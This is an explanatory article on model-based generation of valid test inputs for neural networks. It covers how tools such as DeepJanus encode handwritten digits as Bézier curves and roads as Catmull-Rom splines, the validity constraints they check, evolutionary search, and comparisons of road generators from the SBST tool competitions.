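# Model-based generation of valid test inputs for neural networks

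## What an input model is and why testers use one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It takes in an array of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another, such as a confidence for each class of object the image might show. Developers usually measure its quality on a test set, which is labelled data they keep out of training. A test set holds only what somebody happened to collect, so software engineers have built test generators, programs that produce new inputs to trigger misbehaviours (outputs that differ from the expected one). The system under test may be the network alone or larger software that includes it, such as a simulated car that the network steers.

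An input model is a structured description of an input, with parameters and a procedure for rendering the description into the raw input. A model-based generator changes the parameters instead of editing the raw input directly. For a handwritten digit, the parameters can be the coordinates of a few points that determine the shape of its strokes, which are then drawn as a grid of pixels. For a road, they can be coordinates along the centre line, which a driving simulator uses to render the road.

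### A network has no preconditions

Ordinary software tends to check its inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which should raise an exception when a caller passes it a negative number. This check is a precondition, and testers can define a valid input as one that passes it. A neural network has no such check and requires only that the input array, or tensor, have the right shape. If a classifier of animal pictures receives a photograph of a car, it will return the name of an animal without any error.

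There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the format of the digits in much of this research. That number is 1,889 digits long, and nearly all of those images look like static. Only a tiny fraction are meaningful for a given task, and a generator that edits images can produce meaningless ones without raising an exception.

Failures on inputs that a system is not required to handle reveal little about its quality. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) explains this using two regions: the validity domain, which is the set of inputs the system is required to handle, and the region where the system misbehaves. Only failures in the overlap count against the system. A digit classifier needs repair if it misreads a plain 5, but not if it misreads a scribble that no person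 could read either. The paper connects this to ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, which requires developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that these are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. Failures on meaningless inputs do not help developers meet that requirement.

### Pixels, latent vectors and models

The most direct way to make a new test image is to edit the pixels of an old one. DeepXplore (2017) starts from a seed, an input whose expected output is known, and lightens or darkens the whole image, covers a patch of it with random pixels, or alters random squares. It chooses edits to activate more of the network's neurons and cause a misbehaviour, on the assumption that a small edit doesn't change the label. The technique needs no knowledge of the domain. But, as Riccio and Tonella point out, real cameras seldom produce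 such corruptions unless they malfunction, so the results bear more on security than on everyday function, and small edits keep the search close to its seeds. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) similarly describes pixel methods as simple and usable with any model, but with limited control over whether the result is still meaningful.

Other generators use a generative model, a network that has learned from many examples to turn a short vector of numbers into an image. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. SINVAD uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network encodes images as vectors and another decodes vectors into images. It adds a random number to one element of a vector and decodes the result. The new image can be far from every image in the dataset and still look as if it belongs there. Its visual quality depends on the training data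 and the generative model. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that search paths through latent space often drift toward invalid regions and produce artefacts.

Much recent work still searches a latent space. The tool LATTE, from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), pairs each seed with "anchors" from other classes and moves the seed's vector in a direction that the anchor sets. HyNeA, from *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise step by step. Human raters in the paper's evaluation found HyNeA's images up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier generative tools. That comparison was with other latent-space methods, so it does not show how either tool would perform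 against an input model.

DeepJanus, the tool from Riccio and Tonella's 2020 paper, changes an input model that describes a digit as a chain of Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. In an example from Riccio and Tonella's slides for *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, one segment of a digit runs from (9.0, 20.85) to (11.70, 14.38), and DeepJanus moves one of its control points from (10.22, 17.30) to (8.10, 17.30). The ends of the segment stay in place, the stroke between them curves differently, and a drawing routine turns the result back into pixels. However far the point moves, the result is still a stroke, because this model cannot represent static or random patches.

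The drawback of an input model is that somebody has to write it. Riccio and Tonella had none available for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Weissl and colleagues count it as an advantage of generative methods that they don't need "handcrafted domain models". This is a fair point about effort, but the guarantees come from writing rules by hand, such as the rule that a road must not cross itself, and a learned latent space contains no such explicit rules.

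### The loop from seed to score

DeepJanus follows a sequence that, with variations, serves for model-based generation generally:

1. Obtain the model of a seed. A road is a list of coordinates from the start, so there is nothing to extract. A digit from a dataset exists only as pixels, and the generator first has to trace it into curves.
2. Perturb a parameter. DeepJanus picks a control point at random and displaces it by an amount that it draws uniformly from a range set by the tester.
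3. Check the changed model against the constraints, for instance that the road does not intersect itself.
4. If a check fails, perturb again, and keep going until the model passes.
5. Render the model into the raw input.
6. Run the system under test on it.
7. Score the run by how close the system came to misbehaving. For a digit, the score can be the gap between the network's confidence in the right class and its highest confidence in any other class; for a car, the distance it still had to the edge of the lane.

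After rendering the new input as an image, DeepJanus also checks that it differs from its parent, since a very small shift of a control point can leave the pixels unchanged when the grid is coarse.

Checking inputs before running them saves a lot of time when the system is tested in a simulator. In the braking tests in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018), one simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, whereas checking a few coordinates against a rule takes almost no time. More importantly, an input model makes it possible to write the rule down. "The stroke stays smooth" is easy to ensure for a Bézier curve but very hard to express as a condition on 784 separate brightness values.

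### What "valid by construction" covers

Model-based generators produce inputs that are valid by construction, and the phrase is easy to over-read. Its exact content is clearest in the formalism of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues. They describe a test scenario by a set S of variables for the fixed surroundings (weather, fog, road shape, visibility) and a set I for the initial states of moving objects. Each variable has a domain of permitted values, and a set C of true-or-false constraints links the variables; one of them requires that visibility take its maximum value when there is no fog. The valid tests are then the set

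Z ⊆ D₁ × … × Dₙ × D′₁ × … × D′ₘ

of all assignments that satisfy every constraint in C, where the D are the domains of the variables in S and the D′ those of the variables in I. A generator that draws only from Z cannot produce an invalid test in this sense. The guarantee is real, and it extends exactly as far as the domains and constraints do.

An input can obey every rule of its model and still be unrecognisable to a person. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input for a network as one "recognisable by human domain experts in the input domain", meaning that a person can confidently give it one of the labels the task allows. Among the boundary cases that DeepJanus produced for a well-trained digit classifier, the 2020 paper shows a shape that began as a 5 and no longer resembles any digit, although it still consists of well-formed curves.

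Then there is label preservation, whether the changed input still belongs to the class of its seed. Another of those boundary cases also began as a 5, but its upper part has bent round into a circle, so that a reader could take it for a 9. It is a recognisable digit, hence valid by the human definition. The generator, though, still expects the answer 5. If the network returns 9, the generator records a misbehaviour where the network may simply have been right. This is why a high rate of valid inputs does not by itself make a list of failures trustworthy, and the 2022 study found that the labels of generated inputs do not always survive. (Realism is separate again: a heavily retouched picture of a dog can look thoroughly unreal and remain recognisable as an animal.)

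Labels cause less trouble for roads, because the required behaviour is always to stay in the lane. However, the constraints can allow roads that fall outside the validity domain. Riccio and Tonella require that a road start and end at different points, fit in a square of fixed size, and not cross itself. None of these constraints limits how tight a bend may be, so a road can satisfy all three and still be one that no engineer would build. Riccio and Tonella compared their roads with American highway guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, only after the search had finished.

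### Evolutionary search

Random changes to a seed may take a long time to reach a misbehaviour, so these generators use evolutionary search to guide the changes. The search keeps a population of candidate inputs. In each generation, it copies some of them, alters the copies by mutation (a small random change) or crossover (a mixture of two parents), ranks the candidates by a fitness function and keeps the best for the next generation. With more than one fitness function, there is no single ranking, so the search compares candidates by Pareto dominance, where A dominates B if A is at least as good on every function and better on at least one.

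Suppose a tester wants scenarios in which a pedestrian is close to a car and a collision is near. A scenario with the pedestrian 5 metres away and 1 second to collision dominates one with 8 metres and 2 seconds, because both values are lower. A scenario with 9 metres and half a second has a longer distance but a shorter time than the 5-metre one, so neither dominates the other and the search keeps both. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates make up the Pareto front.

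In evolutionary search, the whole population can settle around one good solution and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Novelty search counters this by rewarding candidates that differ from those already found, but it pushes less strongly toward the best score. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion, a later tool that spreads its tests over a grid of input properties, both try to prevent this crowding.

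### The digit classifier and the simulated car

Two test subjects recur in the founding experiments. One is a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The network was published as an example with the Keras software library and is trained for 12 epochs (passes through the training data). Riccio and Tonella report 99.11% accuracy on the test set, which leaves a developer only 89 errors to study. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, reports 99.8% for the same settings. For comparison, Riccio and Tonella also trained a deliberately poor version by cutting the learning rate, the size of the corrections made during training, from 1 to 0.001, which lowered accuracy to 84.34%. A useful test generator ought to show the difference between the two networks.

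The other subject is a car that keeps its lane in BeamNG, a driving simulator with detailed physics. Its network follows DAVE-2, a design by Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA, and turns each image from the car's camera into a steering angle. The network is trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learns to copy a driver. Here the driver is the simulator's autopilot, which calculates the best angle from the road's geometry. This subject also has a good and a poor version. Riccio and Tonella trained the poor one on a single sine-shaped road and the good one on that road plus 30 others of varied shape.

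Testers can examine such a network offline, by comparing its steering angles with recorded ones, or online, by letting it drive. Zohdinasab explains that online results are harder to judge because every prediction changes where the car goes, and therefore what the camera captures next, and there are no known correct angles for the new images. Testers have to judge the whole drive by whether the car left its lane. An input model suits online testing well because it describes the road and leaves the images to the simulator. Riccio and Tonella could not include DLFuzz, a tool that adds noise to pixels, in the driving half of their comparison because it cannot test a system in a simulation loop.

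Both networks are modest by 2026 standards. Results on them provide evidence about the testing method but almost none about how well current systems read or drive.

### The lineage before 2020

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. *A Taxonomy of Model-Based Testing* (Utting, Pretschner and Legeard, 2006) describes model-based testing as relying on models of the system under test, its environment, or both. Input models are models of the environment, describing what the system will encounter and leaving open how it works inside. The idea also draws on robotics. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) borrowed methods that film and game studios use to create scenery automatically. They generated varied situations for a simulated robot and scored each one for its significance to safety.

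Testers began using search in earnest with driver assistance systems. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. Their domain model included light, weather, road type and parked cars, but the simulator, PreScan, allowed a program to vary only the vehicle and the pedestrian. The test input was therefore five numbers: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position and an angle for the direction of walking (40° to 160°). Three fitness functions guided the search, measuring the pedestrian's distance from the warning areas in front of the car, the time to collision, and the distance between car and pedestrian. Because these measures mix metres with seconds,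 the team used Pareto fronts instead of adding them up.

Their 2018 study examined automatic emergency braking and added the fixed surroundings to the search, using four variables for weather and road whose values alone combine in 11,242 ways. A scenario counted as critical if the system detected the pedestrian with a certainty above 0.5 and the car still hit that person at more than 30 km/h. The algorithm periodically fitted a decision tree to the scenarios it had tried, to identify which ranges of the variables tended to produce critical ones, and concentrated the search there. It found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an evolutionary search without the trees. Engineers could also read the trees to see under what conditions the braking failed.

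These models placed a pedestrian on a road of a given type. AsFault, which Alessio Gambi, Marc Mueller and Gordon Fraser presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2019, evolves the road itself. It assembles each road from segments, combines several roads into a network on one map, and uses a genetic algorithm that favours the road networks on which the car strays farthest from the centre of its lane. The driver need not be a neural network. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) used AsFault's roads to test driving programs that knew the road perfectly and computed their path from its geometry. In 2020, DeepJanus also evolved roads, this time to test a neural network that drove the car. It added handwritten digits as a second kind of input, for which it first had to recover a model from the pixels.

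## How a handwritten digit is turned into curves, changed and redrawn

An MNIST digit is a grid of pixels, with light ink on a dark background. Riccio and Tonella model it in Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format that describes a drawing by the coordinates of its lines and curves. The program Potrace converts the pixels to SVG, and DeepJanus then moves a point in the SVG description. Two graphics libraries, LibRsvg and Cairo, rasterise the result, drawing it as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels again. DeepHyperion uses the same pipeline.

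### From pixels to an outline

Potrace traces the edge of the ink, not the middle of the stroke. A 1 becomes a thin closed shape with two long sides, and a 0 becomes two closed curves, one around the outside and one around the hole. Moving a point on one side of a stroke therefore changes the stroke's thickness as well as its course.

Before tracing, each pixel has to be classed as ink or background. Riccio and Tonella list this step, binarisation, among Potrace's operations, but according to *Potrace Library API* (Selinger, 2017), the calling program chooses the brightness threshold. One Python interface to Potrace, documented on the page *Constants for Bitmap.trace() turnpolicy parameter*, counts any pixel above zero as ink. If the calling program sets no threshold of its own, a faint grey pixel at the edge of a stroke counts as ink just like a white one in the middle, and the traced digit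 comes out a little bolder than the original.

The tracing itself has five steps, as Selinger (2003), in *Potrace*, describes it:

1. Potrace places the image on a coordinate grid whose whole numbers fall on the corners of pixels. It follows the border between ink and background until it returns to its starting point, which gives one closed path. Then it inverts the pixels inside that path and looks for the next one, and in this way it finds the hole in a 0.
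2. It removes specks by dropping every path that encloses fewer pixels than a set number. The default in the Python interface is 2, so a single stray pixel disappears.
3. It replaces each staircase-shaped path with a polygon that has as few sides as possible. One side may stand for a stretch of the path only if some straight line passes within half a pixel of every point on that stretch.
4. It shifts the corners of the polygon by up to half a pixel for a better fit and rounds them off with Bézier curves. A corner stays sharp if its angle is tight or the sides that meet there are long.
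5. It merges neighbouring curves that bend the same way, wherever a single curve fits almost as well.

Selinger designed the program for high-resolution scans, such as scanned company logos, and warns that no tracing algorithm works well on very small bitmaps. His example is a 10-point screen font at 75 dots per inch, whose letters are about ten pixels high. Inaccuracies in tracing matter less for scanned handwriting, because its shapes are already inexact. A digit on a 28-pixel grid falls somewhere between the two cases.

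The resulting model is small. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses the same representation and shows a 3 with 13 control points, or 26 coordinates, instead of 784 brightness values.

### What one shift does to the outline

Each curved segment is a cubic Bézier curve. It has a start point z₀, an end point z₃ and two control points between them, z₁ and z₂, which pull the curve toward themselves but usually do not lie on it. As t runs from 0 to 1, the formula

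z(t) = (1 − t)³z₀ + 3t(1 − t)²z₁ + 3t²(1 − t)z₂ + t³z₃

gives every position along the segment. Each position is a weighted average of the four points, since the weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

For example, a perfectly round 0 might have an outer radius of 8 pixels and be centred at (14, 14). Selinger gives the placement of control points that best imitates a quarter circle, which for one quarter of this outline is z₀ = (22, 14), z₁ = (22, 18.42), z₂ = (18.42, 22) and z₃ = (14, 22). At t = 1/3 the weights of these points are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, so the curve passes through (20.91, 18.04). If a mutation moves z₁ right by 0.6, to (22.6, 18.42), the point at t = 1/3 moves right by 0.6 × 12/27, or about 0.27, to (21.17, 18.04).

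The curve moves furthest at t = 1/3, where the weight of z₁ is greatest. That weight is 3t(1 − t)², and its derivative, 3(1 − t)(1 − 3t), is zero at t = 1/3, which gives a maximum of 12/27 = 4/9. An end point has a weight of 1 at its own position, so moving it shifts the outline there by the full 0.6. The adjoining segment moves too, because each segment starts where the previous one ends.

| Position on the segment | Outline moves, if z₁ shifts by 0.6 | Outline moves, if z₀ shifts by 0.6 |
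|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (start) | 0 | 0.60 |
| t = 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| t = 1/2 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| t = 2/3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| t = 1 (end) | 0 | 0 |

The 0.6 is the largest shift in Riccio and Tonella's configuration for digits, and the smallest is 0.01. They give no unit, but it is most likely the width of one pixel, because neighbouring pixel corners lie one unit apart in Selinger's coordinates and DeepHyperion compares the control points directly with the 28 by 28 grid. If so, a single mutation of a control point moves the edge of a stroke by at most about a quarter of a pixel. In the example from the slides, a control point moved 2.12 units, from 10.22 to 8.10. This is over three times the largest single shift in this configuration, and it moves the outline by up to 0.94 units.

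### The checks and what they guarantee

DeepJanus chooses a start point, an end point or a control point at random and moves it. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues) requires only that the moved points stay inside the 28 by 28 grid and that the redrawn image differ from its parent. DeepJanus evolves its digits in pairs and also requires the new image to differ from the other member of its pair.

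Checking the points is enough to keep the whole outline in the picture. Every point on a curve is a weighted average of four points, so it lies within the smallest convex shape that contains them. If all four are inside the square grid, the curve is too. The comparison with the parent matters most for the smallest shifts. Shifting a control point by 0.01 moves the outline by at most 0.004 of a pixel. This changes a pixel's brightness by at most about one step on a scale of 255, and rounding can easily cancel it.

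What the representation guarantees, then, is a filled shape with curved or straight edges on an untouched black background.

Riccio and Tonella say that Bézier curves preserve the smoothness and curvature of handwriting and keep images realistic after minor changes, but larger changes can visibly break the smoothness. Each segment is smooth, but the join between two segments is smooth only if it lies on a straight line between the control points on either side. Potrace places the points that way, except at sharp corners. If a mutation moves one of these three points off the line, the outline has a kink. Hardly anyone would see the kink from a quarter-pixel move, but repeated moves can make it visible.

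Nothing in the list stops the two sides of a stroke from meeting, which would break the stroke at that point, and nothing checks whether a shape that started as a 5 is still a 5.

### How small shifts add up

DeepJanus is configured to run its search for 4,000 generations, and a mutated digit that survives becomes the parent of the next one. Quarter-pixel changes can therefore add up over many generations. Steps like these turned the 5 into a shape that resembles no digit.

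Chen and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of this drift. They applied DeepJanus's random mutation to nearly 2,000 correctly classified digits, making one shift per iteration in a random direction and by up to 1.2 units. They then ran the digits that the network misclassified through SelfOracle, a checker that reconstructs an image and flags it as unlike the original data if the reconstruction is poor. The share that SelfOracle accepted fell steeply with more iterations, particularly after the first 200. The network had misclassified only 15% of the digits after 200 iterations but 70% after 1,000, so most of the failures occurred when the digits were already leaving the MNIST distribution.

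A rough calculation suggests why problems begin at about that point. If a digit has 13 movable points, each is shifted about 15 times in 200 iterations. Because random shifts partly cancel, a point's typical distance from its starting position grows with the square root of the number of shifts, reaching about 2.7 pixels after 200 iterations and 6 after 1,000 (ignoring the edge of the grid). On a 28-pixel grid, 6 pixels is enough to close the gap in a 5 or straighten the bend of a 2.

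This was mutation without selection. In DeepJanus, a search selects which digits to keep, the shifts are half as long, and the outcome depends on the network. Riccio and Tonella report that people still recognised the seed's digit in 76.7% of the boundary images for the good classifier and 91.1% for the poor one. The higher rate for the poor classifier is to be expected, since it misclassifies digits that have changed less.

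Fewer shifts would mean less drift, and Chen and colleagues' tool, XMutant, needs fewer because it chooses them using a heatmap, an image that marks the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. It assigns each pixel to a nearby control point and weights each point by the sum of its pixels' heat, after dividing each pixel's heat by the pixel's distance from the point. A point with a higher weight is more likely to be moved next. In the most effective version, the point moves toward the centre of the heat in its own area. This version made the network misclassify up to 77% of the digits after 200 iterations, compared with 15% for random mutation, and SelfOracle's acceptance rate settled at 95%. Most of the gain comes from the choice of direction. When XMutant used the heatmap only to pick the point and moved it in a random direction, the network misclassified between 21% and 27% of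 the digits after 200 iterations.

For digits, XMutant needs access to the inside of the network because its heatmap methods use gradients, whereas random mutation needs only the network's output. Guiding the mutations doesn't change the checks, so a 5 can still turn into another digit. People who judged XMutant's images read about 70% of them as the intended digit.

### What the tracing discards

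An SVG outline of this kind records only where the ink is, so grey levels, texture and colour are lost at the first step. The speck filter treats a hole like any other path, so it can also remove detail that matters. For example, it would fill a one-pixel hole in the loop of a tightly written 6.

MNIST digits lose little in the conversion because they have no colour and their strokes have hardly any texture. Most of the grey pixels lie along the edges of strokes, where the ink covers only part of a pixel. A drawing library that shades each pixel by how much of it the shape covers produces the same kind of grey, so the redrawn digit also has soft edges, though not the original ones. Faint strokes change more, because binarisation either makes them as strong as the rest or removes them.

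A tester can measure the remaining loss by tracing and redrawing each seed without mutating it, then comparing the network's accuracy on the original and redrawn images. Without this check, the network might misread a digit because redrawing altered its edges, and the tester would attribute the failure to the mutation. With other kinds of images, the loss would be too great to ignore. A colour photograph of a house number, for example, would lose the wall, the shadows and the paint, so the redrawn image would no longer be a photograph.

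### The same seed with altered pixels

Riccio and Tonella ran the same seed through DeepJanus and DLFuzz, which adds noise to pixels. DLFuzz's output looks like a blurred, noisy copy of the seed, with the digit's shape unchanged. DeepJanus's output has a clean background and a digit with a different shape, which another person might have written by hand.

Chen and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker in whichever direction increases the network's error. They stopped at a strength of 20% because beyond that the digits were no longer recognisable. FGSM changes the whole image and turns the background, which is completely black in the seed, into a grey pattern, whereas moving a control point affects only the pixels along one piece of outline. The change at a single pixel can be similar in size under both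 methods, since moving an edge by 0.27 of a pixel can change the brightness of a pixel on that edge by about a quarter of the full range.

Chen and colleagues fed images from each tool to VGG16, a network trained on photographs, and treated its internal representation of each image as a point in space. They then computed coverage, the share of real digits with a generated digit nearby. XMutant scored 0.41, DLFuzz 0.34, DeepXplore 0.11 and FGSM 0.05. DeepXplore's score means little because the tool found only 44 failures in 2,000 seeds, too few images to lie close to many digits, while the other tools each contributed 500. The comparison also favours curve models more than one with DeepJanus would have, because XMutant reaches its failures after fewer shifts and its digits therefore drift less. With these caveats, XMutant's large lead over FGSM matches the visible difference between their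 images, but its lead over DLFuzz is much smaller than the visible difference would suggest.

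## How a test road is built from control points and checked

Riccio and Tonella describe each seed road directly by ten control points on a flat map, so it doesn't have to be traced first as a digit does. The first point always has the same position, and the generator places each of the others 25 metres from the one before it, in a random direction. The rest of the scene never changes. The road has two lanes of fixed width, a yellow line between them, a white line along each edge and grass on both sides, and it is always a clear day. The car has to stay in the right-hand lane for the whole road. Zohdinasab and colleagues use the same road model in DeepHyperion.

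### From ten points to camera images

Straight lines between the control points would give the road a corner at each of them. DeepJanus joins the points with Catmull-Rom splines instead, which are smooth curves that pass through the control points. To draw the piece between two neighbouring points P₁ and P₂, it also needs the point before them, P₀, and the point after them, P₃. In the simplest form of the spline, the formula

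P(t) = ½ [2P₁ + (P₂ − P₀)t + (2P₀ − 5P₁ + 4P₂ − P₃)t² + (3P₁ − P₀ − 3P₂ + P₃)t³]

gives every position on the piece as t runs from 0 to 1. The piece starts at P₁ and ends at P₂. At P₁ the road runs parallel to the line from P₀ to P₂, and the previous piece arrives there in the same direction, so the two meet without a corner.

Other forms of the spline account for the distances between the points. All the forms give the same curve for a seed road, because its points are evenly spaced, but slightly different curves once mutations make the spacing uneven.

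DeepJanus computes points along the spline to form the centre line and writes them to a scenario file. BeamNG reads the file, builds the road surface from polygons and puts the car on it. The simulator renders the camera images during the drive, so a tester can change every image from a stretch of road by moving one control point, without editing pixels. The lane markings still converge correctly towards the horizon because the simulator draws them from the new geometry.

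### One shift and three checks

Because a road passes through its control points, shifting one by 5 metres moves the road 5 metres there. The shift also bends the road as far as the second control point on either side, about 50 metres each way, and leaves the rest unchanged. DeepJanus draws the size of each shift from a range of 1 to 6, most likely in metres, the unit Riccio and Tonella use in the formula for their sine-shaped training road.

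After each shift, DeepJanus checks the three constraints on roads:

1. The road starts and ends at different points. Otherwise the car would be at its destination before it moved.
2. The road fits inside a square of fixed size.
3. The road does not cross itself. At a crossing, the instruction to stay in the lane would no longer have a clear meaning.

As with digits, DeepJanus repeats the mutation until a road passes, and only then does the simulator start.

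The second check on a road has to cover the whole curve, not just the control points as for a digit, because Catmull-Rom splines can have negative weights. Halfway along a piece, the weights of the four points are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, and the negative ones push the road outwards. Suppose the left edge of the map is the line x = 0 and four successive control points are (20, −15), (0, 0), (0, 25) and (20, 40), each 25 metres from the last. None of them has a negative x, but halfway between the middle two the road is at x = −2.5, which is off the map.

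The third check is easy to get wrong in a similar way, because a road has width. Two stretches can run so close together that their lanes overlap although their centre lines never touch. A program that checks only whether the centre line crosses itself would accept such a road.

### How tight a bend can get

A simple measure of a bend's sharpness, which the three constraints leave open, is the radius of the circle through three successive waypoints on the centre line:

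R = abc / (4 × area)

Here a, b and c are the side lengths of the triangle that the waypoints form. If the waypoints are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (16, 8), in metres, the side lengths are 10, √(6² + 8²) = 10 and √(16² + 8²) ≈ 17.89 metres. The triangle has a base of 10 metres and a height of 8 metres, so its area is 40 square metres. This gives R = 10 × 10 × 17.89 / (4 × 40) ≈ 11.2 metres, or about 37 feet.

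The 47-foot (14.3-metre) guideline from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials applies at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the car in Riccio and Tonella's simulations. The bend in the example is 10 feet too tight, but a road containing it can pass all three checks.

The calculated radius depends on which points go into the formula. Suppose a road runs straight, turns by 60° at one control point and runs straight again. The circle through that control point and its two neighbours, each 25 metres away, has a radius of 25 metres, which looks safe. But the spline turns mostly near the middle control point, where its radius is only 9.4 metres. Using three points on the curve itself, spaced 4.4 metres apart, gives a radius of 10.9 metres, which is close enough to show that the bend is too tight. A program that checks bends should therefore use closely spaced points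 on the centre line, not the control points.

Mutation can produce a bend of this kind quickly. If a control point on a straight road moves sideways by h metres, the radius at that point falls to about 125/h metres. One shift of 6 metres gives a radius of about 21 metres, which is well within the guideline, but a second 6-metre shift in the same direction reduces it to about 10 metres. DeepJanus runs its road search for 100 generations, so the same point could be shifted more than once.

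*SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It describes the first edition of a competition in which test generators had to produce roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. The organisers' framework accepted a road only if it did not cross or overlap itself, stayed on the map and had no turn so sharp that a car would have to enter the opposite lane. One entry, Deeper, combined Catmull-Rom splines with DeepJanus's mutation operators. None of its roads crossed itself or left the map, but the framework still rejected an average of 42 out of 433 roads per five-hour run. Those roads must have had overly sharp turns, so about one road in ten was invalid for a reason that DeepJanus's constraints do not cover.

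### Rule in the generator or filter afterwards

A tester can enforce a minimum radius as a fourth constraint in the mutation loop or use it to filter roads after the simulations. Riccio and Tonella filtered after the simulations and found that nearly every road on which their better network failed curved more tightly than the guideline allows.

The filter's main drawback is wasted simulation time. Deeper produced 391 valid roads in five hours, or roughly one every 46 seconds. At that rate, a hundred roads that the tester later discards would take more than an hour. If the generator applies the rule instead, every simulation runs on an acceptable road, and every failure is one that the developers may have to fix.

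But a strict generator can hide information. If Riccio and Tonella had enforced the minimum radius from the start, their search would have found hardly any failures of the better network. They could not easily have told whether the network coped with much tighter bends, failed just beyond the limit, or had been poorly searched. Roads just outside the limit are worth simulating when a tool is meant to find where a system begins to fail.

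A strict rule also makes it harder for the search to get from one valid road to another. For example, a road can still be valid after a long straight stretch has moved 10 metres to the side. But if the points move one at a time, moving the first one the full distance makes a bend with a radius of about 12.5 metres, and the generator rejects the road. The search has to move the points in small alternating steps instead, which takes more generations.

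The rule may also not suit the system under test. A car that must handle mountain hairpins or car park ramps will meet tighter bends than a guideline for building highways allows. Building the rule into the generator would exclude those bends from the test, whereas a tester who filters afterwards can change the limit and sort the same results again.

The limit also depends on speed. At 15 miles per hour, a radius of 47 feet gives a sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) of about 3.1 metres per second squared. One of the competition's settings had a speed limit of 70 kilometres per hour, and a bend would need a radius of about 120 metres to keep the same sideways acceleration at that speed. The competition's map measured only 200 by 200 metres, so such a rule would leave little room for bends. The organisers' criterion is much looser, requiring only that a car can take the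 turn without entering the opposite lane.

The generator should enforce the requirements when they state which roads the system must handle. A filter is safer when the only available rule is a general recommendation, provided that the tester has the resources to run the simulations. The competition's framework is a compromise. It sits between the generator and the simulator, rejects invalid roads without running them, and reports them separately. An invalid road never counts as a failure of the car, but producing it uses up some of the generator's time.

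### Other ways to encode a road

The choice of parameters affects which rules are easy to enforce. Control points make it easy to keep a change local but harder to limit the radius of a bend, because the radius depends on several points at once.

Swat, a 2021 entry, builds roads from segments as AsFault does. It generates a random sequence of straights and turns, then rotates and shifts them to fit together. When each turn is a separate segment, a tester can exclude sharp turns from the start. The finished road can still cross itself, because that depends on the whole sequence.

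Frenetic, another entry from 2021, encodes a road by its curvature, 1/R, at successive steps. The road's direction at each step is the previous direction plus the curvature times the length of the step. In this encoding, the highway rule limits each curvature separately to at most 1/14.3, or about 0.07 per metre. The weakness is that a change near the start turns everything after it. If the first part of a straight 175-metre road turns by an extra 10°, the far end moves by about 30 metres, possibly off the map or across another stretch of the road.

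Frenetic had more invalid roads than any other 2021 entry, mostly because of overly sharp turns, so its search evidently did not limit curvature tightly enough for the competition. Two later tools tried to produce fewer invalid roads. AdaFrenetic adjusts the road points, in effect repairing a road instead of rejecting it (*AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*, 2022). FreneticV aims to produce fewer roads that cross themselves.

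Other entrants moved further from hand-placed points. *EvoMBT at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes EvoMBT, which represents possible road configurations as an extended finite state machine, a diagram of states and permitted transitions in which a path yields a road. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes CRAG, which picks combinations of lengths and curvatures systematically, and WOGAN, which uses a generative adversarial network, a generative model that trains against a second network. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes OptAngle, which changed the angles between segments of fixed length and included validity among its search goals, and AmbieGenVAE, which searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on valid roads.

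The table compares nine of these tools in tests of BeamNG.AI, the driving program that comes with the simulator. The figures are averages per run. Runs lasted five hours in 2021 and three hours in 2023 and 2024.

| Tool and year | What the generator varies | Roads per run | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper, 2021 | Catmull-Rom control points | 433 | 90% |
| GABExploit, 2021 | Bézier curves | 393 | 91% |
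| Swat, 2021 | Sequence of straights and turns | 406 | 96% |
| Frenetic, 2021 | Curvature along the road | 511 | 72% |
| CRAG, 2023 | Combinations of lengths and curvatures | 278 | 96% |
| EvoMBT, 2023 | Paths through a state machine | 295 | 100% |
| WOGAN, 2023 | Output of a generative network | 736 | 54% |
| OptAngle, 2024 | Angles between fixed-length segments | 366 | 98% |
| AmbieGenVAE, 2024 | Latent vector of an autoencoder | 343 | 97% |

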